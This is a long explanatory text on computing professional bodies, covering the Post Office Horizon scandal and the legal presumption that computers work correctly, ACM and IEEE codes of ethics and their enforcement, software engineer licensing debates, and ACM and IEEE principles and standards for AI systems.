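Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office made them use Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted them itself. More than 900 sub-postmasters faced charges between 1999 and 2015, according to BCS. Some went to prison. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an act quashing most of the remaining convictions.

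The prosecutors had benefited from a rule of evidence in force since 2000, under which courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the machine had been working properly. Law Gazette traces the section's repeal to a 1997 review by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the other side usually holds the error logs that might do so. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), a briefing note by critics of the rule, calls the challenge "frequently" insurmountable where a large institution runs the system.

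BCS's *Post Office scandal understanding computer evidence in cases* objects that the presumption requires a yes-or-no answer where none exists, because all computers are liable to fail. Suppose a hypothetical network handles six million transactions a day and gets one in a million wrong. Most people would say it works correctly, yet it makes more than 2,000 errors a year. Prosecutors bring cases about branches where the money does not add up, which are also the branches where an error is likely to be found. If 50 branches had shortfalls through theft and 50 through software faults, a record of a shortfall at one of them would leave the chance of theft at 50%, however reliable the network was overall.

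The BCS came late to this argument. Computer Weekly reported sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009. Stephen Mason, a lawyer who edits a textbook on electronic evidence, started researching the presumption in time for the book's 2010 edition, as he explains in Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. The BCS called for an end to the presumption on 28 May 2021, according to WiredGov's *'Computer always right' law must be revisited* (2021). That was five weeks after the Court of Appeal's decision and seventeen months after the High Court's.

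Ministers were not persuaded, and James Cartlidge, a justice minister in 2021 and 2022, said the government had "no plans to review the presumption". The barrister Paul Marshall attacked that statement in *Naivety of computer evidence leaves door ajar for more miscarriages of justice*. In January 2024 a television drama about the sub-postmasters caused a national outcry, and BCS repeated its call that month in *Computer is always right law must be urgently reviewed*. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Computer Weekly attributed this to the scandal itself, and the dates support that view.

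### Professional discipline

The charter lets the society speak publicly and gives it a code of conduct to enforce. In early 2024 the BCS promised "any appropriate action under our Code of Conduct" once the public inquiry into Horizon and other cases had finished. According to the business news site Business Biscuit, police were by then investigating two former Fujitsu experts who had given evidence at trials. The BCS has not announced a disciplinary finding against anyone over Horizon.

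The BCS has a good reason to wait, since a hearing before a criminal trial could prejudice the trial. But it can discipline only its own members, and an engineer it expelled could carry on working in the same job. The Solicitors Regulation Authority has also held back decisions on the lawyers involved until the inquiry reports, but a solicitor who is struck off, unlike an expelled BCS member, cannot practise.

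### Reform of the presumption

Most of the pressure to change the law came from members of the House of Lords. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed ending the presumption in April 2024 and tried again that December. Parallel Parliament (2024), which republishes parliamentary debates, records Lord Arbuthnot pointing out that the minister answering for the government in December had put her name to the April proposal while in opposition.

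In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, its reply to the ministry's call for evidence, BCS said the presumption should be "changed so it is fit for purpose". This is softer than its earlier demand to end the presumption, and easier for a ministry to accept.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and barrister, proposed in February 2026 to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The old section had not always protected people. The Post Office also prosecuted sub-postmasters in the 1990s on figures from an earlier program, Capture, while section 69 was still in force. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Lord Beamish describes a postmistress in Northumberland who was prosecuted in 1998 and learned only in 2026 that her conviction had been overturned.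 A rule about proof does little for defendants who cannot afford an expert or who plead guilty to avoid prison.

In March Chakrabarti offered a narrower version, which would have removed the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or that the court found reliable. The minister, Baroness Levitt, answered that about 90 per cent of criminal cases involve some computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial. She said that if prosecutors had to prove every device reliable, defence lawyers would make them do it. Cases of rape and domestic abuse often depend on messages from social media companies abroad, which British police cannot compel to certify their systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026).

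Arbuthnot answered the fear of paralysis by pointing out that courts still function in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, in Germany, which expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and in India, which has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. According to Parallel Parliament, he took these examples from a letter Levitt had sent him, though she said the comparisons needed more work. Kidron asked how defendants could raise a doubt about a system they had no access to. Levitt said that once they raised a real issue, the prosecution would have to prove the computer accurate beyond reasonable doubt. That does not help a defendant who cannot get the information needed to raise the issue, so the promise of fuller disclosure matters more than the burden of proof.

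Levitt also reported that the call for evidence had shown no consensus that the presumption was a problem. Some respondents blamed the Horizon convictions on prosecutors who withheld evidence, and experts who wanted reform could not agree on a definition of computer evidence. The BCS, as a computing society, was well placed to supply a definition and had offered an answer in its response, but the experts did not agree on it.

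Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment in return for a promise of new court rules for cases where computer evidence could decide an issue. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft on 1 May 2026 for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) describes the draft as a way to promote compliance with two existing sections on hearsay. One of them, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that information a person entered into a machine was accurate. Horizon could corrupt entries that a sub-postmaster had typed correctly, so rules limited to that section would not cover the fault that caused the harm. The committee's June minutes record no further decision on the draft, and by mid-2026 the presumption itself was still law.

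At its June meeting, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that an expert's report should state what regulation applies to the expert, or that none does, but it put off a final decision until the family courts had settled a similar proposal (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). A software expert would usually have to state that none applies. If judges began to notice this, the BCS's registers would have a use in court that the charter alone has never given them.

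### Whether the charter made a difference

The society gave evidence to the privacy inquiries of the 1970s, before it had a charter, and American agencies gave ACM members seats on advisory panels for their expertise. The society had held its charter for 37 years when it called for a change in the law over Horizon, and ministers rejected the idea. The peers who later forced the subject onto the agenda relied on barristers and on JUSTICE, a law reform charity whose paper *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) set out the case for the February amendment.

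The charter may have helped with the school curriculum, because the department needed a respectable body to convene the outsiders who would draft it, and both bodies it chose had charters. But the form of government probably mattered more. One minister in London could replace the ICT curriculum for England with a speech and a consultation, whereas in the United States the states and thousands of local districts decide what schools teach. The ACM helped to found an association for computer science teachers in 2004 and published model curricula, but campaigners then had to persuade the states one at a time. In 2024, ten years after programming became compulsory from the age of five in England, about 60 per cent of American public high schools offered a basic course in computer science.

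## Codes of ethics and the licensing of software engineers

Like the BCS, other computing societies have little power to discipline the profession. They can write a code of ethics for everyone in it, but they can punish only their own members, authors and conference attendees. Defenders of codes reply that the rules mainly help to prevent misconduct, by teaching programmers what to refuse and giving them something to show a manager. Supporters of licensing want the state to bar unqualified people from the work. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society split over licensing in 2000, a year after they jointly published the most demanding of the codes.

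### What the codes require

The ACM replaced its 1966 guidelines with a full code in 1972, borrowing the layout of the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers. It had five broad canons, "ethical considerations" explaining them, and disciplinary rules that bound every member. Under one rule, a member who saw that proposed work might harm the public had to tell the employer or client. If the employer or client overruled the warning, the member could build the system without breaking a rule.

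ACM's 1992 code gave members duties beyond those they owed their employers. They had to report "system dangers that might result in serious personal or social damage", and if their superiors did nothing, it might be necessary to "blow the whistle". Capricious or misguided reports could themselves do harm, according to the same passage. Members also remained responsible for the consequences of work they did against their own judgement, so they could no longer use orders as an excuse, although no clause quite required them to disobey.

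A joint task force of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, led by the computer ethics specialist Donald Gotterbarn, wrote the 1999 *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. The code allows engineers to approve software only if they have good grounds to believe that it is safe, meets its specification and passes appropriate tests. They must disclose any actual or potential danger to "appropriate persons or authorities", and they owe an employer confidentiality only where that is consistent with the public interest. Managers must not ask an engineer to break the code or punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. Engineers should also avoid businesses that are in conflict with the code. However, the words "as appropriate" introduce each of the code's lists of duties, so a reluctant engineer can easily argue that a duty does not apply in a particular case.

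Gotterbarn also chaired the task force that rewrote the ACM's own code, according to ACM's booklet of the final text. ACM (2018) announced the new version on 17 July 2018. An earlier draft had kept the 1992 threshold of "serious" harm for reporting, but the final text dropped it. Members must now report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", according to a copy of ACM's code, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders fail to act. In Communications of the ACM, the drafters said they had turned down requests for precise definitions of "harm" and for separate rules on security and AI because social values change and case studies are easier to revise than a code. The final version nevertheless singles out machine learning. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* quotes the code's rule that a system whose future risks nobody can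 reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, or should not be used.

The IEEE's code is much shorter. In November 2017 its board voted unanimously to strengthen the clause on public safety. In the version revised to June 2020, which Idaho State University reproduces, members promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. *Participant Behavior* (2026), a set of slides from the IEEE's standards arm, summarizes the code's core principles as integrity, fair treatment of others and not injuring people by false or malicious action. It omits the duty to disclose danger, perhaps because the slides are for people attending meetings.

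| Code | Harm to the public | Refusing work | Reporting danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 1972 | Consider public health, privacy and welfare | No rule | Tell the employer or client |
| ACM, 1992 | Avoid harm and assess social consequences | Obeying against one's own judgement is no excuse | Report to superiors, then perhaps blow the whistle |
| ACM and IEEE Computer Society, 1999 | The public interest comes first | Do not approve software without good grounds to think it safe | Tell appropriate persons or authorities |
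| ACM, 2018 | The public good is paramount | Keep a system with unpredictable risks out of use unless someone reassesses it often | Report any risk of harm, then perhaps blow the whistle |
| IEEE, revised 2020 | Public safety, health and welfare are paramount | Take on only work one is qualified to do, or disclose one's limits | Disclose dangers promptly |

AAAI adapted the ACM's code for AI professionals. Wolf (2024) reported in the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* that the International Federation for Information Processing, which links national computing societies, had adopted the code, and that the ACM was discussing adoption with the BCS.

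### How the societies handle complaints

Anyone can send the ACM a complaint that a member has broken its code. Under the procedures that ACM had in force in August 2022, a complaint should normally arrive within 180 days of the event, and then goes through these steps:

1. The chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics decides whether the complaint falls within the policy and contains enough facts to pursue.
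2. Staff or committee members interview the people involved, read the documents and recommend whether to continue. They aim to finish within six months.
3. The chair decides whether the member broke the code and proposes a penalty, which can range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion.
4. A member who rejects the penalty goes before the ACM's Council, or, if both sides agree, a panel of three Council members chosen at random.
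5. The Council votes in secret on whether the violation more likely than not occurred, and then on the penalty. Each decision needs the votes of three-quarters of all Council members.

ACM's president used to decide appeals alone. A committee now hears them, and members who appeal must give it new evidence or other substantive information.

This procedure suits misconduct at a conference better than a fault in a product. Software defects can take years to come to light, although the chair may accept a late complaint. The ACM may also decline or postpone any case that has led to a lawsuit or a government investigation, or in which another organisation has a greater interest. Deferring to the courts is sensible for a society that cannot compel anyone to produce documents, but disastrous software usually leads to lawsuits and investigations, so the code is least likely to be of use in the most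 harmful cases.

Few people file complaints under the code. In a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, the committee on disclosure counted 5 to 10 a year, of which 2 to 5 fell within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. It put complaints about publishing at roughly 100 a year. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists fewer publishing complaints, with a peak of 82 in the 2025 financial year, 62 of them about authorship or plagiarism. By either count, most of the ACM's disciplinary work concerns academic papers.

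The heaviest penalty is expulsion, usually with a ban on taking part in ACM activities. In June 2021 the Council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a computer engineering professor at the University of Florida. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* describes how Li gave a student the names of the people reviewing the student's paper and the scores they had given it, and had the student draft comments that two reviewers then posted. The ACM barred Li from publishing with it until 2036. It imposed a 25-year ban in another case, in which conference organisers added citations of their own work to other people's papers. Such bans can ruin an academic's career but would have little effect on a programmer who has never written a paper.

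Outside publishing, the main known use of the codes is against harassment. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced that its board had suspended a senior member for five years under the clause on harassment. The ACM receives 10 to 15 harassment complaints a year, which it handles under a separate policy. Neither society has publicly punished a member for harm done by a product, though either may have done so privately, since both keep most cases confidential. When the ACM considered telling its community more about serious cases, a law firm warned that the risk of a defamation claim was "significant".

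In October 2021 the ACM Council also extended the code to everyone who receives an ACM award, members or not, and it can now revoke an award after an investigation, according to Hanson's *Ethics and Values in the ACM Awards Program*. Many award winners hold senior posts at technology companies. In March 2022 Moshe Vardi, a former editor of the ACM's magazine, criticised such companies and their technical leaders for profiting from detailed records of people's behaviour, a business he called "perfectly legal, and enormously profitable" but unethical (quoted in theodp, 2022, *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*). The code covers individuals, however, so a complaint would have to show what one executive did, and company decisions usually involve many people.

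In 2021 the IEEE made its ethics complaints process easier to use. Members now have five years to report a breach of professional ethics, up from two, and a separate committee reviews conduct cases, as The Institute (2021) reported. But the IEEE accepts reports only about its own business and activities. It will not consider complaints about members' employers, so a member who follows the code by disclosing a danger at work, and loses their job for it, cannot take the matter to the IEEE. It suggests that members who need help with an employer find their own lawyer.

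### When the IEEE supported whistleblowers

In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit district (BART), which was building a railway around San Francisco, dismissed three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. That October, three weeks after the line opened, a train failed to slow down and ran off the end of the track at Fremont. The dismissed engineers sued, and in 1975 the IEEE filed a friend-of-the-court brief arguing that every engineer's contract implies a duty to protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for acting on that duty breaks the contract. The parties settled, and no court ruled on the argument.

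In 1978 the IEEE's board charged a new Member Conduct Committee with disciplining members who broke the code and supporting members who got into trouble for upholding it. The first member it supported was Virginia Edgerton, who lost her job after warning that New York City's police dispatch system might slow down. ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV* records that Edgerton had telephoned an IEEE volunteer for help in 1977. In 1996 the IEEE opened an ethics hotline to advise members and refer support cases to the committee.

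Within two years the board and its executive committee had closed the hotline, ended the support and removed the volunteers who had argued for them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*. A 2005 rule formally barred the committee from helping members in disputes with employers, though the IEEE still required members to report danger. The account comes from some of the removed volunteers, who wanted the services back and say the board never published its reasons. The board probably feared liability, because a member who acted on bad advice could sue. The IEEE's members also include the managers accused in such cases.

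### The 2018 experiment

The ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions, and McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill set out to test that in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The researchers, at North Carolina State University, first asked colleagues to recall ethical decisions from their own work, but the colleagues had trouble remembering or felt uncomfortable. The researchers instead sorted 82 posts from an online forum for programmers into six themes, such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. From these they wrote 15 scenarios, then added six from an earlier experiment on business students. They tried all 21 on nine graduate students and kept 11, preferring those on which the graduate students disagreed.

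The participants were 63 third-year students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The control group, 34 students and 56 professionals, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. Participants then read the 11 scenarios in random order and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

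The code had no observed effect. In both the student and professional samples, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario. Excluding the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the background page did not change the result.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cut a car's pollution when it detected an emissions test. Of the professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 of 49 said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of 56 in the control group. Another scenario offered a choice between copying work to a personal drive and staying late at the office. Nearly all the students chose to stay late, 27 of 29 with the code of ethics and 32 of 34 without it, so there was almost no room for the code to improve their answers.

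The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. An increase from 40 to 50 per cent in the share of professionals giving a particular answer would matter a great deal across a whole profession, but a comparison of 49 people with 56 would miss it about four times in five, even before correcting for testing 11 scenarios. The control group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared the ACM's code with a general appeal to ethics.

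The experiment also could not test the effect of years of training, because participants saw the code for only minutes. They had nothing to lose, whereas a real developer who refuses to write cheating software may be risking a job and may need the code mainly to show a manager. The researchers acknowledged that they had measured intentions, not behaviour. Their results are good evidence that showing people a code just before a decision has little effect, but only weak evidence about a code's other possible effects. In NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill still called keeping the code up to date "an admirable thing for ACM to do".

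The study also found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the scenarios had been willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The researchers suggested that familiar scandals might teach developers more than principles do. But the researchers had not assigned students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who follow such stories may already be more cautious. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, a review of the paper, noted the small sample. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, though it had been worldwide news, so the question probably missed many people who knew of it. Teachers could easily test the idea by giving one class the Volkswagen case and another class the code.

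### Whether programmers know the codes, and when codes work

Only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students in the 2018 experiment knew that the ACM had a code. In the same year, Stack Overflow asked developers around the world who was most responsible for code that does something unethical. About 58 per cent chose upper management, and about 20 per cent chose the developer who wrote it. All the societies' codes hold that the developer shares the responsibility.

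Later researchers have mostly studied ethics at work in general, and seldom the ACM or IEEE codes. Researchers led by Aastha Pant surveyed 100 AI practitioners for a 2024 paper. Most were reasonably familiar with the idea of AI ethics, mainly from workplace rules and policies. A team led by David Gray Widder surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 for a 2023 study, and found that many had serious ethical concerns but lacked the power to act on them. Some feared for their income, and others were held back by their organisation's incentives. Better publicity for a code would not solve these problems, because they do not come from ignorance of the rules.

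The ACM's ethics committee wants to reach practitioners but is not well placed to do so. By Wolf's count, 4 of its 21 members in June 2024 worked in industry, and only one was early in their career. However, Lee (2026), a software practitioner, used the ACM code to judge AI coding assistants in a November blog post, *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation*, and called the code one of the clearest in the field. Lee credited it jointly to the ACM, the IEEE and the International Federation for Information Processing, although the IEEE has its own code. A single post does not show how many others use the code this way.

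Research on other occupations suggests that enforcement matters more than wording. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no significant effect. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined more than thirty years of research on unethical choices in organisations. After controlling for other influences, they found that having a code had no detectable effect, while a code that the organisation enforced was associated with markedly better behaviour. An employer can enforce a code far more easily than a professional society can, because it sees the work and pays the salary.

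Some voluntary societies do enforce their codes of ethics. The International City/County Management Association (ICMA), whose members run local governments, says it has about 13,000 members and receives between 50 and 70 ethics complaints a year. The ACM has about eight times as many members and receives far fewer complaints under its code. ICMA also publicly censures and expels members for conduct in their jobs. City managers work in public, and a censure can deter councils from hiring them, whereas few software companies check whether a programmer belongs to the ACM. However, more complaints do not always mean better enforcement, and ICMA warns that people now use them as a political weapon.

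### Texas and the ACM's withdrawal

Licensing would give a profession a penalty that employers could not ignore. Texas law already barred people without a state licence from offering their services to the public as engineers, and in June 1998 the state's engineering board became the first in the United States to recognise software engineering as a discipline. No suitable exam existed, so the board licensed experienced people based on their records, requiring at least 12 years of engineering work and nine references, five from licensed engineers.

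The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had been working together since the early 1990s to make software engineering a recognised profession. This work produced the 1999 code and a guide to the "body of knowledge" that every software engineer should have. Many in the Computer Society saw licensing as a natural next step. The ACM, under its president Barbara Simons, set up a panel to study the question, and in May 1999 its Council opposed licensing on the grounds that it was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. In 2000 the ACM left the joint committee that coordinated the work, because its leaders thought the committee had become too closely identified with licensing on the model of civil and mechanical engineering.

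Work on licensing continued after the ACM withdrew. The IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA backed the development of a national exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes engineering exams for all the states, first offered it in April 2013. In March 2018 NCEES announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019. Only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings.

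The licensing exam was a commercial failure, given that the United States had more than a million software developers at the time. Almost no software job required the licence, and candidates usually also had to pass a general engineering exam covering subjects such as statics and thermodynamics, which most programmers had never studied. Chartered status in Britain, which is also voluntary, has attracted few IT workers for similar reasons. The failure of a voluntary licence does not settle whether compulsory licensing would be wise. The ACM can claim that its 1999 judgement held up, but its opposition probably did little to cause the exam's failure, since employers had never asked for the licence.

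Canada protected the title "software engineer" more strictly. Provincial engineering regulators objected to unlicensed people using it, and Alberta's regulator took technology companies to court. In 2023 a judge ruled that the employees in one case were not practising engineering and that their title did not mislead the public. Alberta's government then changed the law to let people in software jobs use the title without a licence.

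### The case for and against compulsory licensing

The best argument for compulsory licensing is that it strengthens the position of an engineer who refuses to approve software. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve the software in a radiotherapy machine, an employer who dismissed one engineer for withholding approval would have to hire another with the same legal duty and the same licence to lose. The 1999 code has a similar rule on approving software, but a company can ignore it and give the job to someone who has never read it. Licensing also allows the state to punish incompetence. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design.

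States license doctors and pilots because patients and passengers cannot judge their competence, and they cannot judge software either. David Parnas, the critic of missile defence, argued in 2002 for licensing software engineers as other engineers are licensed in Canada, where he had worked. He thought that employers could not tell who had mastered the basics of the subject and that universities had no agreed core to teach. He also argued that waiting for a perfect body of knowledge would mean waiting for ever, and that older branches of engineering had begun licensing before their own knowledge was complete.

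Opponents replied, with good reason, that passing a test of general knowledge does not show that someone can write safe flight-control software, and that the skills needed for aircraft, banking and games differ greatly. A licence might therefore reassure the public without making anything safer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, specialists in safety-critical software, led an ACM task force that examined licensing people who work on such systems and advised against using the existing engineering licence. Courts would also have trouble judging malpractice, because they need an accepted standard of practice and software engineers disagreed about which methods worked.

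A general licensing requirement would also exclude many self-taught programmers, and could make it illegal for volunteers to contribute to free software. In 2015 a White House review of research on licensed occupations found little evidence that licensing improved quality, and considerable evidence that it raised prices. Most American states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products from licensing. A law with that exemption would not have covered the Volkswagen engineers, although an American court sentenced one of them, James Liang, to 40 months in prison in 2017.

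Parnas's side had the better argument about the engineer's power to refuse, but the ACM was more persuasive about licensing the whole occupation. A narrower rule could keep much of the benefit by requiring a named, accountable person to approve software for particular dangerous uses. American aviation already works roughly this way. The Federal Aviation Administration examines the evidence that flight software is safe and authorises individual engineers to make some of the safety findings on its behalf. It chooses them for their experience with the type of system and does not require a state engineering licence.

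## AI principles, standards and statements, 2016 to 2026

Codes of ethics and licences apply to people, but from 2016 the ACM and the IEEE also wrote rules for AI systems. Banks, employers and courts were by then using software to help decide who got a loan, a job interview or bail. The people affected often could not find out how the software had produced its result, and sometimes the organisation that had bought it did not know either.

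### The ACM's principles

In January 2017 USACM approved a Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability, and its European counterpart approved the same principles on 25 May, according to ACM. ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee (2022), a submission on federal research strategy, lists the seven principles: awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Accountability is the most demanding because it makes an institution responsible for its algorithms' decisions even if nobody can explain in detail how they were reached. A bank, for example, cannot excuse a refusal by saying that its model is opaque. The explanation principle is weaker because it only encourages institutions to explain. In ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias*, USACM's chair,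 Stuart Shapiro, accepted that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased results.

In October 2022, the American and European committees issued a longer list of nine principles, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (lead authors Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022). It begins with whether a given system should be built at all. Under the statement, designers need expertise in the field where people will use the system, authority to deploy it and a scientific basis for its purpose. Software that infers personality from photographs of faces has no such basis and, according to the statement, should not be deployed. The statement also asks developers to let outsiders test their systems and to drop contract terms that discourage researchers from publishing the results. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to grant a copyright exemption to researchers whose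 main obstacle was a lack of such access.

Under the 2022 list, systems should be more transparent where they can do more damage, as in hiring, housing or credit. The list also explains that the most accurate setting is rarely the best one, because some errors do more harm than others. In medicine, a missed diagnosis can be much worse than a false alarm, while a false alarm in a criminal court can put an innocent person in prison. But none of the nine principles contains a number that an inspector could check. A system's carbon emissions, for example, should be "reasonable" for the accuracy its users need, and the developer decides what is reasonable. Baeza-Yates and Matthews called the principles "inspirational" and left liability to the law.

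In June 2023 the two committees adapted four of these principles to generative AI and added four more, on limits to deployment, ownership of what the systems produce, people's control over their personal data, and public records of errors so that providers can correct them. Jeanna Matthews, who helped write both lists, said in BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023) that using ChatGPT to write a poem was one thing, but that some high-risk uses needed regulation. The ACM's short briefing on generative AI, by David Leslie and Francesca Rossi, went further. According to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023), it described several large-scale risks that required a rapid, internationally coordinated response.

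### The call to suspend facial recognition

The ACM's most forceful request on AI concerned facial recognition. In December 2019 NIST had reported that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee's *Statement on Principles and Prerequisites for the Development, Evaluation and Use* (30 June 2020) urged governments and companies to suspend the technology immediately wherever they could foresee that it would prejudice people's rights. The suspension would last until legislators had passed comprehensive rules and would not cover harmless uses, such as unlocking one's own phone.

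The committee also set conditions for any later use. Operators would have to give notice before switching a system on, publish a description of its training data and its performance on a standard test, keep as little data as possible, and report error rates by sex, race and other relevant characteristics.

A hypothetical example shows why separate error rates for each ethnic group matter. Suppose software compares the faces of 100,000 passers-by with a police watch list. It wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the 90,000 people in one ethnic group, and one in 1,000 of the 10,000 people in another. That produces nine false matches in the larger group and ten in the smaller. The overall rate of 19 in 100,000 looks low, but the smaller group makes up a tenth of the crowd and receives more than half of the false matches.

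The committee argued mainly from bias and error, as the word "unbiased" in the statement's full title suggests. This argument was persuasive in 2020, but it weakens as the software improves. Many campaigners also objected to accurate facial recognition, because it lets the police follow anyone through a city. The committee mentioned privacy and personal liberty, but did not say whether it would accept mass identification by a system that made no mistakes.

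By the time the statement appeared, IBM, Amazon and a third company had already cut back their facial recognition businesses in the week after protests over the police killing of George Floyd, according to New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Boston's council had voted for a ban on 24 June, and Biometric Update's *ACM’s U.S. Policy Committee pushes for facial recognition suspension* reported the mayor's signature together with the ACM's call. But the committee had begun work before these events. On 26 May the ACM's president, Pancake (2020), wrote in *Apologizing for the Poorly-Written Tweet* that a statement was in the final stages of preparation. She was apologising for a social media post about face masks and facial recognition that readers had taken as an endorsement of the industry. The committee issued the statement five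 weeks later.

The privacy campaign group EPIC publicised the ACM's statement the day it was issued, in *ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee Calls for Immediate Suspension of Facial Recognition* (2020). Congress did not enact a suspension. Some cities and states restricted police use, though Virginia later loosened its restrictions. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match, and the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit barred them from making arrests based on a match alone. Unlike the ACM's statement, his case had a named victim and a judge who could enforce the terms.

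### The IEEE's standards for AI

The IEEE's standards arm started a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016 and published a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* that December. Several hundred volunteers contributed to a second draft in 2017 and a finished edition in 2019. The finished edition has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, people's control of their data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse and competence. Both drafts had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but the finished edition does not. It warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

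Unlike the ACM, the IEEE could turn its principles into technical standards, and the initiative led to a family of standards numbered from 7000. IEEE 7001 (2021), on transparency, defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators, so a buyer can require, say, level 3 for investigators. Other standards in the family cover the handling of personal data, bias in algorithms, and systems that imitate empathy. The IEEE also runs a certification scheme, CertifAIEd, whose assessors examine a product for accountability, transparency, privacy and bias. Vienna's city government received an early certification for software that helps handle residents' e-mail.

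### How IEEE 7000 works

IEEE 7000 sets out how a design team should find the human values that its product affects and build them in. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe the process. Sarah Spiekermann, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Till Winkler was a member. An organisation first has to commit time and money to the work and involve people outside the team. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the team, which then proceeds as follows:

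1. It describes the planned system, where people will use it and whom it will affect.
2. It asks those people, or their representatives, three questions taken from moral philosophy. What would be the good and bad effects if everyone used the system? What would long use do to the users' character? Which personal principles does the system touch that people want society to keep? A fourth question can come from the local culture's own ethical tradition.
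3. It sorts the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the qualities that make up each one, such as informed consent. It then adds anything that the law or the philosophical literature includes and the interviews missed.
4. Managers and stakeholders rank the core values. They have to consider, among other things, whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and what existing ethical guidelines require.
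5. For each quality the team writes an "ethical value requirement" and enters it in a register.
6. It meets each requirement by changing how the organisation works, by designing features into the system, or both, and tests the result against the register.

Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of an app that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop so that staff can come and help them. One requirement might be that customers can consent easily, based on information a layperson understands. To make that testable, the team could require that nine out of ten customers in a trial (an invented figure, not one from the standard) can correctly say who receives their location. If only six can, the team has to rewrite the notice. The value of helpfulness leads to a different kind of requirement, that the shop hire enough staff to answer the help button.

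The process produces long lists. In three case studies each participant named 16 to 19 values on average, and students studying a telemedicine start-up found 54 ways its platform could harm a value and 63 values it promoted. Spiekermann and Winkler think teams do better when they start with interviews rather than a ready-made list of principles. Students who had read such a list chose privacy as the shop app's main ethical issue, while others who visited the shop and talked to older customers chose helpfulness. That comparison cannot settle whether starting with interviews is better, because the two groups differed both in what they had read and in whether they had met customers. The case studies also do not show that products designed this way treat people better than other products do.

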